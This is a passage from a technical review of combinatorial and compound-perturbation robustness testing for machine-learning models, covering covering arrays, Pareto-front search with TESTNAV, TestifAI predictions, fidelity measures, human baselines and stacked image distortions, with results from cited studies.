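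They also leave out each condition on its own, so they can detect a harmful pair without showing that the combination caused the harm. Suppose the system detects 90% of pedestrians in the clean test, 80% at night with a dirty lens, and 60% in each of the two rainy tests. At least two explanations fit these results. Rain might lower detection by 25 percentage points and the other two conditions by 5 points each, with no interaction. Or each condition might lower detection by only 5 points alone, with rain lowering it by another 20 when combined with either darkness or a dirty lens.

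| Conditions | Among the four tests | Detection if rain is harmful alone | Detection if rain interacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (000) | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Night, dirty lens (011) | Yes | 80% | 80% |
| Rain, dirty lens (101) | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Rain, night (110) | Yes | 60% | 60% |
| Rain (100) | No | 65% | 85% |
| Night (010) | No | 85% | 85% |
| Dirty lens (001) | No | 85% | 85% |
| All three (111) | No | 55% | 35% |

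The ambiguity arises because, in the four tests, night is present exactly when one of rain and dirt is present without the other. Comparing the night tests with the day tests therefore mixes the effect of night with any interaction between rain and dirt. The comparison gives a loss of 5 points under both explanations, but under the second, the average loss from night across all eight combinations is 15 points. Statisticians call this mixing of effects confounding, and it affects all three conditions in the same way.

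A *full factorial design* for three conditions runs all eight combinations and separates every effect, including the three-way interaction. Seven tests, leaving out the one with all three conditions (111), are enough to measure how each pair interacts when the third condition is absent. The number of tests in a full factorial design doubles with each added condition, so the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at one severity would need $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ tests. Testing only the clean input, each corruption alone and each pair would take $1 + 15 + 105 = 121$.

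Covering arrays and factorial designs also have different purposes. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, experimenters choose balanced designs, in which every pair of settings appears equally often, so they can fit a statistical model to the results. A covering array only has to include each combination once, so it often needs fewer tests. It suits a tester who wants to trigger a fault and can then look for the cause by other means.

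### Generating a covering array

IPOG, the algorithm in NIST's free ACTS tool, builds a test suite one factor at a time. For pairwise coverage, it starts with every combination of the first two factors, here rain and night (00, 01, 10 and 11). It then adds the dirty lens to each combination, choosing the value that covers the most new pairs. The values 0, 1, 1 and 0 cover every remaining pair and give the four tests above.

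Adding a fourth factor, such as motion blur, requires more than four rows. Setting blur to 0, 1, 1 and 1 in those rows covers most of the new pairs, but no row has rain, night or a dirty lens without blur. One extra test, 1110, covers these three pairs, for a total of five tests (0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110) instead of the full 16.

*AETG* builds the array one test at a time. CASA, one of the generators listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), uses simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. Finding the smallest possible array is a hard mathematical problem, so most tools produce a small one that may not be the smallest.

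The number of tests needed for $t$-way coverage grows roughly as $v^t \log n$ for $n$ factors with $v$ values each, so raising $t$ adds far more tests than adding factors does. Kuhn and colleagues report that IPOG needs 444 tests for three-way coverage of 20 factors with five values each, and 3,019 for four-way coverage. With 30 factors, the four-way total rises only to 3,749. Random testing needs many more tests to reach full coverage because the last few combinations take a long time to turn up. Three-way coverage of 10 factors with four values each takes 151 tests with IPOG and about 914 at random.

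Some combinations are impossible, so the generator needs the constraints before it starts. If the third factor were glare from a low sun instead of a dirty lens, test 011 would put sun glare into a night scene. Deleting that test would also remove the suite's only dry night and its only dry scene with glare. A generator that has the constraint from the start produces five valid tests, such as 000, 101, 110, 010 and 001. Constraints can also exclude inputs that are possible but useless, such as an image too dark for anyone to label.

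### Measuring the coverage of an existing dataset

Testers often have a dataset already and want to know which combinations it lacks. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *combinatorial coverage* as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that appear at least once. Kuhn gives an example with four two-valued variables and the tests 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. The variables form six pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of values, which makes 24 in total. The second and third variables appear together only as 00 and 11, so half of their combinations are missing. The tests cover 19 of the 24 combinations, or 79%. Adding the tests 1101, 1011 and 1010 brings coverage to 100%. Kuhn applied the same measurement to a set of spacecraft tests with 82 variables.

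For driving images, the variables could be weather, time of day and road type. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* summarises 2020 work by Gladisch and colleagues, who used coverage in this way to decide which images to collect next. A related measure in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) compares two datasets, so it can identify combinations that occur in operation but not in the training data. Many image collections have no labels for such conditions. *Input Distribution Coverage*, by Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, instead measures coverage over features that a neural network learns from the images.

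A dataset can have high coverage and still contain too few examples of some combinations for a reliable estimate. BDD100K's validation set contains 286 rainy-night images, but one would be enough to count the combination as covered. Coverage also depends on how testers divide continuous conditions into categories. If "rain" includes everything from drizzle to a downpour, a dataset that pairs night only with drizzle will appear to cover rainy nights.

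### Does the interaction rule hold for learned models?

The ventilator fault was in a particular branch of the code, and two settings were always enough to trigger it. A neural network has no separate branch of code for handling rain at night. Each perturbation shifts the network's internal values, and the output becomes wrong when the total shift is large enough.

This removes the reason to expect a small maximum. Suppose a classifier scores the correct label 10 points above any other, and each perturbation reduces that margin by 1.5 points. Any six perturbations leave a margin of 1 point and a seventh makes the answer wrong, so the failure needs seven factors even though their effects on the margin only add up. An image with a starting margin of 2 points would fail after two perturbations. The number of factors needed therefore depends on the input and the severity levels as well as on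 the model. The interaction rule still applies to the ordinary code around a model, such as the software that decodes and resizes its images.

The counts behind the rule come from conventional software, but NIST extends it to autonomous systems with neural networks and suggests that testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can give high assurance. For driving systems, NIST quotes a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues, in which three-way tests found every listed type of fault, while random and search-based tests did not in every experiment. That result supports combinatorial testing of complete driving systems, but it does not establish the maximum number of factors that combine to cause failures in the networks inside them.

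#### Steering models

Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested the rule's main assumption directly on neural networks. They used three models, Autumn, Chauffeur and Rambo, that predict a steering angle from camera images, and 19 road images covering different angles. They used seven transformations (blur, brightness, contrast, rotation, scale, shear and translation), with ten values each. For each image, they kept only the values that changed every model's prediction by at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 2.5 degrees. They generated a pairwise array from the remaining values, usually with about 120 tests.

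Each transformation had passed the 2.5-degree limit alone on all three models, but many combinations failed it. For one image, 29 of 121 tests failed with Autumn and 95 with Chauffeur. Chauffeur failed more than half of the tests on seven of the 19 images, while Rambo passed every test on eight. Single-factor tests at these values would have found none of these failures.

The failures don't require an interaction, though. Two transformations that each move the prediction by 0.06 in the same direction pass alone and fail together, because 0.12 is over the limit. A test image can also have up to seven transformations, so a failure does not show that any particular pair was responsible. Rotating or shifting the road can also make the original angle wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also count how often the three models disagree. They did not compare their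 arrays with random combinations. In a follow-up, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues compared how many neurons different test images activate and left the comparison with random testing for later.

#### The cost of heavy stacking

Covering arrays generally apply too many perturbations to each image. In ordinary software, most settings are equally normal, such as running on Linux or Windows, but a perturbation is harmless only at level zero. Consider a pairwise array for the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions with six levels each, including zero. If every level appeared equally often, a typical image would have 12 or 13 corruptions at once. Nearly all such images would be unrecognisable, so a classifier's failure on them would reveal little.

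A constraint can limit each test to two active corruptions, but the suite then needs far more tests. There are 105 pairs of corruptions and 25 combinations of non-zero severities for each pair, which makes 2,625 tests. Allowing three active corruptions lets one test cover three pairs, but the total is still at least 875. The unconstrained array could in principle have as few as 36 tests, because each test covers one combination of severities for all 105 pairs. Testers who want recognisable images therefore have to run many more tests or choose fewer severity levels.

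#### Combinations of learned features

*Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) presents CIT4DNN, a method that combines features of the image content instead of stacking corruptions. A generative network first learns to describe each training image with a few numbers that capture properties such as the slant and thickness of a handwritten digit. CIT4DNN divides the range of each number into 20 equally probable intervals, builds a three-way covering array over the intervals, and turns each row into an image. Constraints keep the rows within a chosen band of probability, so the tester can generate typical or rare images.

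For handwritten digits, 14,658 typical images produced 768 faults (5%), and 16,073 very rare images produced 3,145 (20%). The fault rate rose slightly for pictures of clothing and stayed at 6% for simulated driving scenes. The typical and very rare sets both had three-way coverage, so the difference for digits reflects the rarity of the images, not the number of factors the tests combined. A fault here means that two networks trained for the same task gave different answers, or clearly different angles for driving. This criterion misses errors that both networks make, and it can count an ambiguous digit as a fault.

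Random sampling needed between 3.3 and 7.2 times as many tests as Dola and colleagues' arrays to reach full three-way coverage of typical images. For very rare images, it failed to reach full coverage within an hour. This comparison measured coverage and time, so it doesn't show whether the arrays find more faults per test than random images do. Dola and colleagues used three-way arrays in all their fault counts, so the experiments also can't show whether covering pairs would have been enough.

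#### Covering arrays against a complete set of results

A more direct check is to run every combination and count how many of the failures a covering array would have caught. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for four models that answer questions about photographs. It used five kinds of image perturbation, such as blur, and five kinds of text perturbation, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Every question therefore had 40 tests with a single perturbation and 400 that combined one image perturbation with one text perturbation.

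Two of the models passed the clean test and all 40 single tests on many questions: 540 for Qwen2.5-VL and 658 for Qwen3-VL. Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one of the 400 combinations on 29% of its questions, and Qwen3-VL did so on 26%, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed. Some of these failures are due to the number of attempts, since each question had ten times as many combined tests as single tests. Random variation between runs explains few of them, since about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang repeated the tests.

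They then compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations, and counted how many of the affected questions each choice would have found:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest perturbations first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The arrays beat random selection, but even the best of the 64 found fewer affected questions than starting with the strongest perturbations did. This is partly because Wan and Wang treated the kind of image change, its strength, the kind of text change and its strength as four separate factors. An array of 25 tests then includes blur with typing errors only once, at one of 16 combinations of strength. If the tester instead uses two factors, the version of the image and the version of the question, pairwise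 coverage requires all 400 tests. The amount of testing needed for pairwise coverage of the same system can therefore vary greatly with how the tester defines the factors.

Starting with the strongest perturbations can also miss failures. Among questions on which the models passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% and 11% still led to a failure at some milder combination. Each strength level changes different letters in the question, so the strongest version does not include the milder changes. The learned order is a simple search for damaging combinations, and it needs complete results from earlier models.

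#### Predicting three-way results from pairs

Testers who want to estimate average accuracy, rather than find every failing case, may need few tests beyond pairs. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) ran all single and paired perturbations on five tasks, including traffic-sign recognition and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. With three perturbations at six levels, they measured 91 configurations and predicted the other 125 using a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The error in average accuracy was below 7% overall, and the method needed 60–80% fewer model runs than full testing. The error reached 10.9 percentage points in the region where all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher.

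This method should be expected to make errors at high severity, because a random forest averages the results it was trained on and so can't predict that three perturbations will do worse than the most harmful pair in its training data. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of three-way tests improved the predictions, and they recommend doing so when testers suspect effects that don't appear in pairs. For 15 corruptions at one severity, a tester could run the 121 clean, single and paired tests and then a random sample of the 455 possible triples. If the triples score well below the predictions from pairs, the suite needs more triples and probably some combinations of four.

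## How can testers find damaging combinations that are still fair tests?

Damaging combinations are hard to find because there are so many combinations to test. Testing a classifier on 10,000 images under all 1,296 configurations of four perturbation types takes about 13 million predictions, and ten types would give about 60 million configurations. Many combinations also ruin the input. If a photograph is so dark, noisy and blurred that nobody could tell what it shows, a wrong answer is not evidence of a weakness in the model. A search designed only to find failures will end up with such inputs, because the surest way to cause a failure is to set every perturbation to its maximum.

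### Conditions for a fair test

A combined test is fair if it meets three conditions:

- The correct answer stays the same. One synonym swap usually keeps the meaning of a question, but five swaps may change it.
- The input still contains enough information to find that answer.
- The perturbations could occur together where people will use the system, and the tester applies them in a realistic order.

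Perturbations that are fair on their own can be unfair when combined. For example, a number plate might be just readable with either blur or noise, but unreadable with both. Testers therefore have to check that the combined input is still fair. To estimate how often a system fails in everyday use, they need combinations in realistic proportions, but when searching for weaknesses, they can include rare ones.

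### TESTNAV and the Pareto front

Arif and colleagues designed TESTNAV to look for severe failures on inputs that still resemble the originals. It represents each combination as a list of severity levels, one for each perturbation. In their image tests, (0, 5, 0, 0) means the strongest glass blur alone, and (1, 5, 1, 1) means the same blur with mild speckle noise, brightening and pixelation.

Each configuration $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ gets two scores. The first is the performance lost,

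$$\delta(\boldsymbol{\theta}) = \max\big(\psi(\mathcal{D}) - \psi(\mathcal{T}_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}),\, 0\big),$$

where $\psi$ is a measure such as accuracy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean test set and $\mathcal{T}_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}$ is the perturbed one. The other is *fidelity*, $\rho(\boldsymbol{\theta})$, which measures how closely the perturbed inputs resemble the originals. Both run from 0 to 1, and the tester wants both to be high.

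One configuration *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Take four imaginary configurations:

| Configuration | Performance lost | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| A: mild blur | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B: mild blur and mild noise | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| C: strong noise | 0.15 | 0.70 |
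| D: everything at maximum | 0.80 | 0.05 |

B dominates C because it causes a larger loss and keeps the input closer to the original. A, B and D form the front. D is on it even though its images are ruined, because no other configuration causes as large a loss. The front is therefore a shortlist, and the tester still has to decide which configurations on it are fair.

TESTNAV searches for the front with NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm from 2002:

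1. Choose 110 configurations at random and measure both scores for each.
2. Create up to 110 new configurations by mixing the severity levels of existing ones and randomly changing some levels.
3. Measure the new configurations, pool them with the old ones and rank them all. Undominated configurations come first, followed by those that would be undominated if the first group were removed, and so on.
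4. Keep the best 110. If only part of a group fits, keep the members whose scores differ most from their neighbours' scores, so that the search retains a variety of trade-offs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

### What the complete results contain

To check the search, Arif and colleagues also ran all 1,296 configurations on four tasks and worked out the true fronts. One task was recognising small photographs. Another was judging whether two questions mean the same thing, with synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation changes as the perturbations. The other two were writing code for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems, with changes to the spelling, letter case, spacing and line breaks of the instructions. Each task had two fidelity measures (explained below), which gave eight fronts:

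| Task and fidelity measure | Configurations on the front | One active perturbation | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | 27 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Images, KID | 27 | 4 | 7 | 14 | 2 |
| Question pairs, chrF | 13 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Question pairs, BERTScore | 12 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| HumanEval, BERTScore | 17 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| MBPP, chrF | 24 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
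| MBPP, BERTScore | 30 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 6 |

Of the 170 entries, 140 have two or more active perturbations, so testing one perturbation at a time would miss most of them. But adding perturbations seldom produces a good trade-off. For images under SSIM, 9 of the 20 possible configurations with one perturbation are on the front, compared with only 2 of the 625 with four. Being on the front doesn't show that perturbations interact, since two perturbations whose harms simply add up can also reach it.

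The models are old and fairly weak: CaiT-S36 for images, RoBERTa-base for question pairs and CodeGen-2B-mono for code. CodeGen-2B-mono solved 38 of the 164 clean HumanEval problems (23.2%). One more failure changes that score by 0.6 percentage points, so chance could decide whether a configuration is on the front. A newer model might fail under different combinations, but TESTNAV would work the same way on it because it needs only the model's outputs.

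### How much the search saves

To find a whole front, TESTNAV had to evaluate between 35.8% and 89.3% of the space, or about 464 to 1,157 configurations. In the worst case, it skipped only about a tenth of them.

Testers with a smaller budget care more about how early a search finds most of the front. Arif and colleagues plotted the share of the front found against the number of configurations tried, and measured the area under the curve. Trying configurations in random order scores about 0.5, and TESTNAV scored between 0.646 and 0.730. It did best of the four methods on three of the eight fronts (both image fronts and MBPP with chrF).

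Greedy search did best on all three BERTScore fronts. It changes one severity level at a time, moves to the best neighbouring configuration and restarts when no neighbour is better. On question pairs it scored 0.782, against 0.651 for TESTNAV. An ordinary genetic algorithm did best with chrF on question pairs and HumanEval. Both methods combine the two goals into a single score, the lower of performance lost and fidelity. In the imaginary example above, this score would rank C (0.15) ahead of A (0.10) and D (0.05), even though C is the only one not on the front.

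Arif and colleagues suggest that Pareto search helps most when the front is broad. But the number of configurations on the front doesn't predict which search wins, since greedy search also won on the largest front, MBPP with BERTScore. The comparison may also favor TESTNAV, because the researchers tried 64 versions of its settings, chose the one that most often recovered the fronts of these same four tasks, and then gave the genetic algorithm the same settings.

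A search that looked only for large losses scored between 0.185 and 0.384, worse than random order, because it leads to ruined inputs. A search that looked only for high fidelity scored between 0.612 and 0.771. The top of that range is higher than any of TESTNAV's scores, so on at least one front, a search that ignored the model's failures did better than TESTNAV.

A simple alternative is to start by running each perturbation alone and every pair. Together with the clean input, these make up 171 configurations, or 13% of the space, and include 92 of the 170 entries (54%) in the table of fronts. The share is 78% for images under SSIM but only 25% for both code tasks under chrF, so this approach finds many good candidates quickly but can still miss most of a front. An evolutionary search should be more useful in spaces too large to test completely, but Arif and colleagues tested TESTNAV only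 where they could run every configuration.

*VLA-GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, instead ranks single factors by how far they lower the score, builds combinations from the most damaging ones, and keeps a representative set for full testing. This method needs few runs, but it can miss factors that do little harm alone and a lot together.

### Estimating combinations with TestifAI

TestifAI, the earlier method by Arif and colleagues, can reduce the number of runs further by predicting results for three or more perturbations from those for singles and pairs. With four perturbations, it measures the same 171 configurations and predicts the other 1,125. A user can then ask for the average accuracy in any region, such as "zoom above level 2, or brightness at level 5 with blur at level 1".

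Arif and colleagues also checked whether single perturbations and pairs are the right tests to measure. They trained the predictor on sets of equal size, chosen either at random from the whole space or in order, with single perturbations first and then pairs. The ordered sets consistently gave smaller errors for both three and four perturbations.

For perturbations that act independently, they also propose multiplying the single-perturbation accuracies. Like Sawada and Kasahara's product, this shortcut leaves out the division by clean accuracy, so it can make harmless perturbations look as if they interact. The random forest doesn't use the shortcut, so the error doesn't affect its predictions.

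TestifAI can predict fidelity the same way it predicts accuracy, so testers can skip combinations that would probably ruin the input. The average error in predicted fidelity was close to zero on three of the five tasks and about 0.1 on the other two.

A tester could combine TestifAI and TESTNAV by measuring single perturbations and pairs, predicting both scores for every other configuration, and running only those predicted to be near the Pareto front. Because the random forest's predictions can be too optimistic at high severity, the tester should also run a few randomly chosen severe combinations.

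### PROBE and the laptop-refurbishing robot

*Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026) applied NSGA-II to a robot that the Danish Technological Institute is developing to replace laptop screens. The robot finds screws with an object detector, and a detection error can leave a job unfinished or damage the laptop.

Their method, PROBE, adds a soft-edged patch of colour near the labelled objects. Seven numbers describe the patch: two for its position, one each for its radius and the softness of its edge, and three for the changes in blue, green and red. Each colour can change by at most 48 on a scale from 0 to 255. The search tries to lower three quantities at once:

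- the detector's average confidence in correct detections
- the overlap between the predicted and true boxes
- the size of the perturbation, which is the share of the image affected multiplied by the strength of the change relative to the maximum

A patch that covers 2% of the image at half the maximum strength has a size of 0.01.

Isaku and colleagues tested three versions of the detector and gave PROBE and random search 20,000 evaluations per image in each run. Of PROBE's patches, 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4% caused a failure, compared with 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% for random search. PROBE's successful patches were also smaller. For the first two detectors, most failures were wrong labels, while the third more often put the box in the wrong place.

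These percentages describe patches that an algorithm selected for causing failures, so they don't estimate how often the robot would fail in a workshop. The images for this comparison also came from the detectors' own training data. On 25 separate images, patches found for the second detector made the first detector fail 29.8% of the time, but patches found for the first made the third fail only 0.8% of the time. Old failure cases can therefore be useful for testing a new version, but passing them is weak evidence that the new version is robust.

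PROBE changes the settings of only one kind of perturbation, so it isn't a compound test. The same search could cover several kinds if testers added their settings to the existing seven. It could also choose any strength within the limits, whereas TESTNAV uses fixed levels. The limits on size and colour probably keep the screws visible, but adding more perturbations would make that less certain, so testers would need another way to check that the screws are visible.

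### What fidelity measures miss

Arif and colleagues used four fidelity measures in TESTNAV:

- **SSIM** (structural similarity) compares each image with its original in small windows, looking at brightness, contrast and pattern.
- **KID** (kernel inception distance) compares two whole sets of images, using features that a neural network extracts from them.
- **chrF** counts the short runs of characters that two texts share.
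- **BERTScore** represents each word in its context with a language model, then matches it to the most similar word in the other text.

All four measure resemblance, and an input can closely resemble the original after losing the part that matters. Covering the number on a distant speed-limit sign changes few pixels, so SSIM stays high although nobody can read the limit. Shifting the whole picture slightly can lower SSIM a lot but leave the sign readable. KID doesn't compare each image with its own original, so if a tester shuffled the photographs in a set without moving their labels, KID would be about zero while most labels became wrong. In a text, one wrong letter can turn "now" into "not", which barely changes chrF.

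In the TestifAI experiments, Arif and colleagues found that some images were identifiable while others with the same KID score were not. The number of perturbations was no better a guide to whether an image was identifiable. When they compared two versions of one image with the same total severity, the one with four perturbations had a KID of 0.043 and looked usable, while the one with three had a KID of 0.088 and probably wasn't.

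The choice of measure also changes which combinations a tester will report. On the image task, 4 of the 27 configurations on the SSIM front have three active perturbations, compared with 14 of the 27 on the KID front.

Another problem is that TESTNAV calculates performance lost and fidelity as averages over the whole test set, so the failures could come mainly from the images that a configuration damaged most. For example, darkening might leave most photographs clear but turn the darkest ones black. A tester using SSIM can check for this by comparing the scores of the failed images with those of the rest.

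### Testing people on the same inputs

Testers can check directly whether an input is still usable by showing it to people. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require that a change that doesn't affect people's accuracy shouldn't affect the model's either. About 2,000 people saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each one contained a car. For each of eight transformations, Hu and colleagues estimated how much visual change it took for people's accuracy to begin to fall, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (all visual information lost).

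The limit was 0.77 for contrast, 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for defocus blur. A single fidelity cut-off would therefore be too lenient for contrast or too strict for blur. A cruder measure is unlikely to solve this problem, because Hu and colleagues built their scale on one that other research had found to match human opinion better than the alternatives.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 14 corruptions, 16 categories and 7,718 people. No model in the comparison matched people over the whole range of visual change. The paper also found that some corruptions, such as different kinds of noise, affect people in similar ways, so testers might be able to use results for one in place of another and run fewer tests.

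Both experiments used one corruption at a time, and their limits don't carry over to combinations. An image may be unreadable if it combines the most frost and the most blur that people can tolerate separately. Testers need human answers for the combined images, and they can collect far fewer by checking only the configurations on a Pareto front. If five people each judge 100 images per configuration, checking 27 configurations takes 13,500 answers, while checking all 1,296 takes 648,000. People should also have as long as they need. A fifth of a second allows a fair comparison between human and machine vision, but it underestimates what someone could work out from the image with more time.

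### Using a reference solver

Human failure alone is not enough to reject a test, because people sometimes fail on inputs that still contain the answer. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people and 58 vision models on six artificial distortions, such as covering a photograph with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. The people had 2.5 seconds to view each image. The best model did much better than the best person on stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

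Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted images were still solvable. They trained a large vision model on more than 336,000 images with the same distortions and tested it on different images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on images broken into vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on images with stickers. A model trained this way is a *reference solver*. Its high score is not evidence of general robustness, because it was trained on the exact distortions in the test, but accuracy above chance shows that the images still contain some of the information needed to solve them.

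A reference solver's failures are harder to interpret, because the remaining 32.6% of sticker images might be impossible, or a better solver might get them right. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023), ordinary networks trained on single corruptions rarely did better than chance on images with five or six corruptions at once. A network with a separate component to undo each corruption usually did better on the same images, so the ordinary networks' scores underestimated how much information was left in them.

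For a compound test, the solver should train on the combinations themselves. In robotics, the solver could be a person who steers the arm using only the robot's camera images. A planning program that knows every object's exact position can show that the task is physically possible, but not that the cameras provide enough information to do it.

### Removing degenerate mixtures

Some combinations don't belong in a test suite because they make no sense or leave nothing to measure. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that use external tools, excludes many pairs of incompatible perturbations. For example, one perturbation corrupts a tool's reply while another replaces the reply with an error message, so there is nothing left to corrupt. It also excludes combinations where the success rate approaches zero.

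Excluding combinations with near-zero scores makes sense for ranking models, since a test that every model fails can't separate them. It is risky for measuring how much harm combinations do, because it can remove the most serious failures, where every model scores zero on a solvable task, along with the impossible tests. A tester can't distinguish the two from the models' scores alone. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, for instance, all five robot policies scored 0% on one three-way combination, which could mean that the policies are weak or that the task is impossible. After a score like that, a tester should have a person or a reference solver try the task, and remove the combination only if there is good evidence that nobody could succeed.

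## What happens to image and speech recognition under stacked distortions?

Older image classifiers usually lose more accuracy under stacked distortions than the independence baseline predicts. The excess ranges from about one percentage point to more than 20, depending on the images, the training and whether someone chose the distortions to cause errors. There is much less evidence on newer models, because the large benchmarks used to test them mostly apply one distortion at a time.

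### Small shifts and rotations

One of the simplest experiments uses only two factors. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) shifted images at random by up to about 10% of their size, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, or did both. They tested standard classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and ImageNet. The last three columns of the table below show the baselines applied to their scores.

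| Images | Clean | Shift | Rotation | Both | Additive prediction | Independence | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 98.6% | 95.7% | 94.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 73.2% | 67.9% | 63.4% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 64.7% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under both changes is 11 points below the independence prediction and also below the other two predictions in the table. ImageNet shows the same pattern, with a shortfall of only one or two points. On MNIST, the result depends on the scale.

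Cropping could explain some of this, since shifting a rotated picture can push more of the object out of the frame. To check, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. With the border, the CIFAR-10 network lost 22 points under random shifts and rotations instead of 32, but the ImageNet network lost 27 instead of 13. Cropping is therefore not the main cause of the losses. But the bordered test has no scores for random shifts or rotations alone, so it can't show how much of the interaction remains.

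Training on randomly shifted and rotated images removed almost all of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. The trained network scored 90.9% under both changes and 90.0% on clean images. On ImageNet, the same training raised accuracy under both changes to 68.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 76.0% to 66.0%.

### Distortions chosen to cause errors

Random changes give a rough idea of performance in ordinary use, while an adversarial test looks for the change that most harms recognition of each image. Engstrom and colleagues tried 25 shifts, 31 rotations and all 775 combinations of the two. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier got 66.2% of images right under every shift, 24.7% under every rotation and 2.8% under every combination. If shifts and rotations caused errors independently, the last figure would be about 18%. But the comparison is uneven, because the combined search tried 775 changes on each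 image and the separate searches tried at most 31, so it had more chances to find an error.

The MNIST results show that many failures require both a shift and a rotation. The classifier got 89.8% of digits right under every shift and 71.0% under every rotation, so it must have got at least 60.8% right under all the shifts and rotations applied separately. It got only 26.0% right under every combination. At least 34.8% of the digits therefore failed only when a shift and a rotation occurred together.

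Engstrom and colleagues also combined shifts and rotations with a pixel attack, which changes every pixel slightly in whatever way misleads the classifier most. The combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. Training against pixel attacks did not protect against shifts and rotations. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way scored 58.3% on randomly shifted and rotated images, compared with 60.9% for the standard network.

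Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, stacked up to six perturbations: changes to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, a rotation of up to 10 degrees, and a pixel attack. Their method adjusts the strength of one perturbation in small steps, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error, then passes the altered image to the next perturbation. It either shuffles the order at random or searches for a more damaging order. The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 classifiers under the five perturbations other than the pixel attack, alongside predictions that assume the perturbations act independently, calculated from the single-perturbation scores.

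| Training | Clean | Most damaging single perturbation | Independence prediction | All five, random order | All five, chosen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 71% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| Against pixel attacks | 87.0% | 70.8% | 51% | 31.5% | 21.3% |
| Against combinations | 82.3% | 78.3% | 71% | 69.9% | 66.0% |

The ordinary classifier scores 11 points below what independence predicts even in random order, and the one trained against pixel attacks scores 20 points below. Neither shortfall is clear evidence of an interaction at fixed strengths, because the method chooses new strengths for each combination and can try up to five orders, which again gives a combined attack more chances than a single one. For the ordinary classifier, the shortfall also depends on the scale, since adding the log-odds shifts predicts 37%, which is lower than either of its combined scores.

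When the perturbations are applied in random order, the classifier trained on combinations comes within two points of the independence prediction. This training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, but the classifier outperforms the ordinary one when all five perturbations are present.

On ImageNet, Hsiung and colleagues added the perturbations one at a time. An ordinary classifier with 76.1% clean accuracy scored 50.9% under the hue change alone, then 45.8%, 33.4%, 25.8% and 21.1% as saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast were each added. Adding the pixel attack reduced accuracy to zero, but that last step is weak evidence about interactions, because the pixel attack alone reduced an ordinary classifier to zero on CIFAR-10.

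### Training on single corruptions and testing on combinations

Collecting training images for every combination is impractical, so it would help if a network could learn each corruption separately and then cope with several at once. Mason, Sarkar and colleagues tested this in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*. They trained networks on clean images and on six corruptions, one at a time: changed contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise (random extreme pixels), inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 combinations, counting different orders separately. These were all 30 ordered pairs, 40 combinations of three, and 30 each of four, five and six. The images were handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 photographs and the faces of 388 people.

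They compared three kinds of training. The ordinary kind teaches one network to classify all seven versions of the images. Contrastive training also pushes the network to represent an image in the same way whatever its corruption. If $z_r^{(i)}$ is the network's internal representation of image $i$ under corruption $r$, the extra penalty for two versions of the image is

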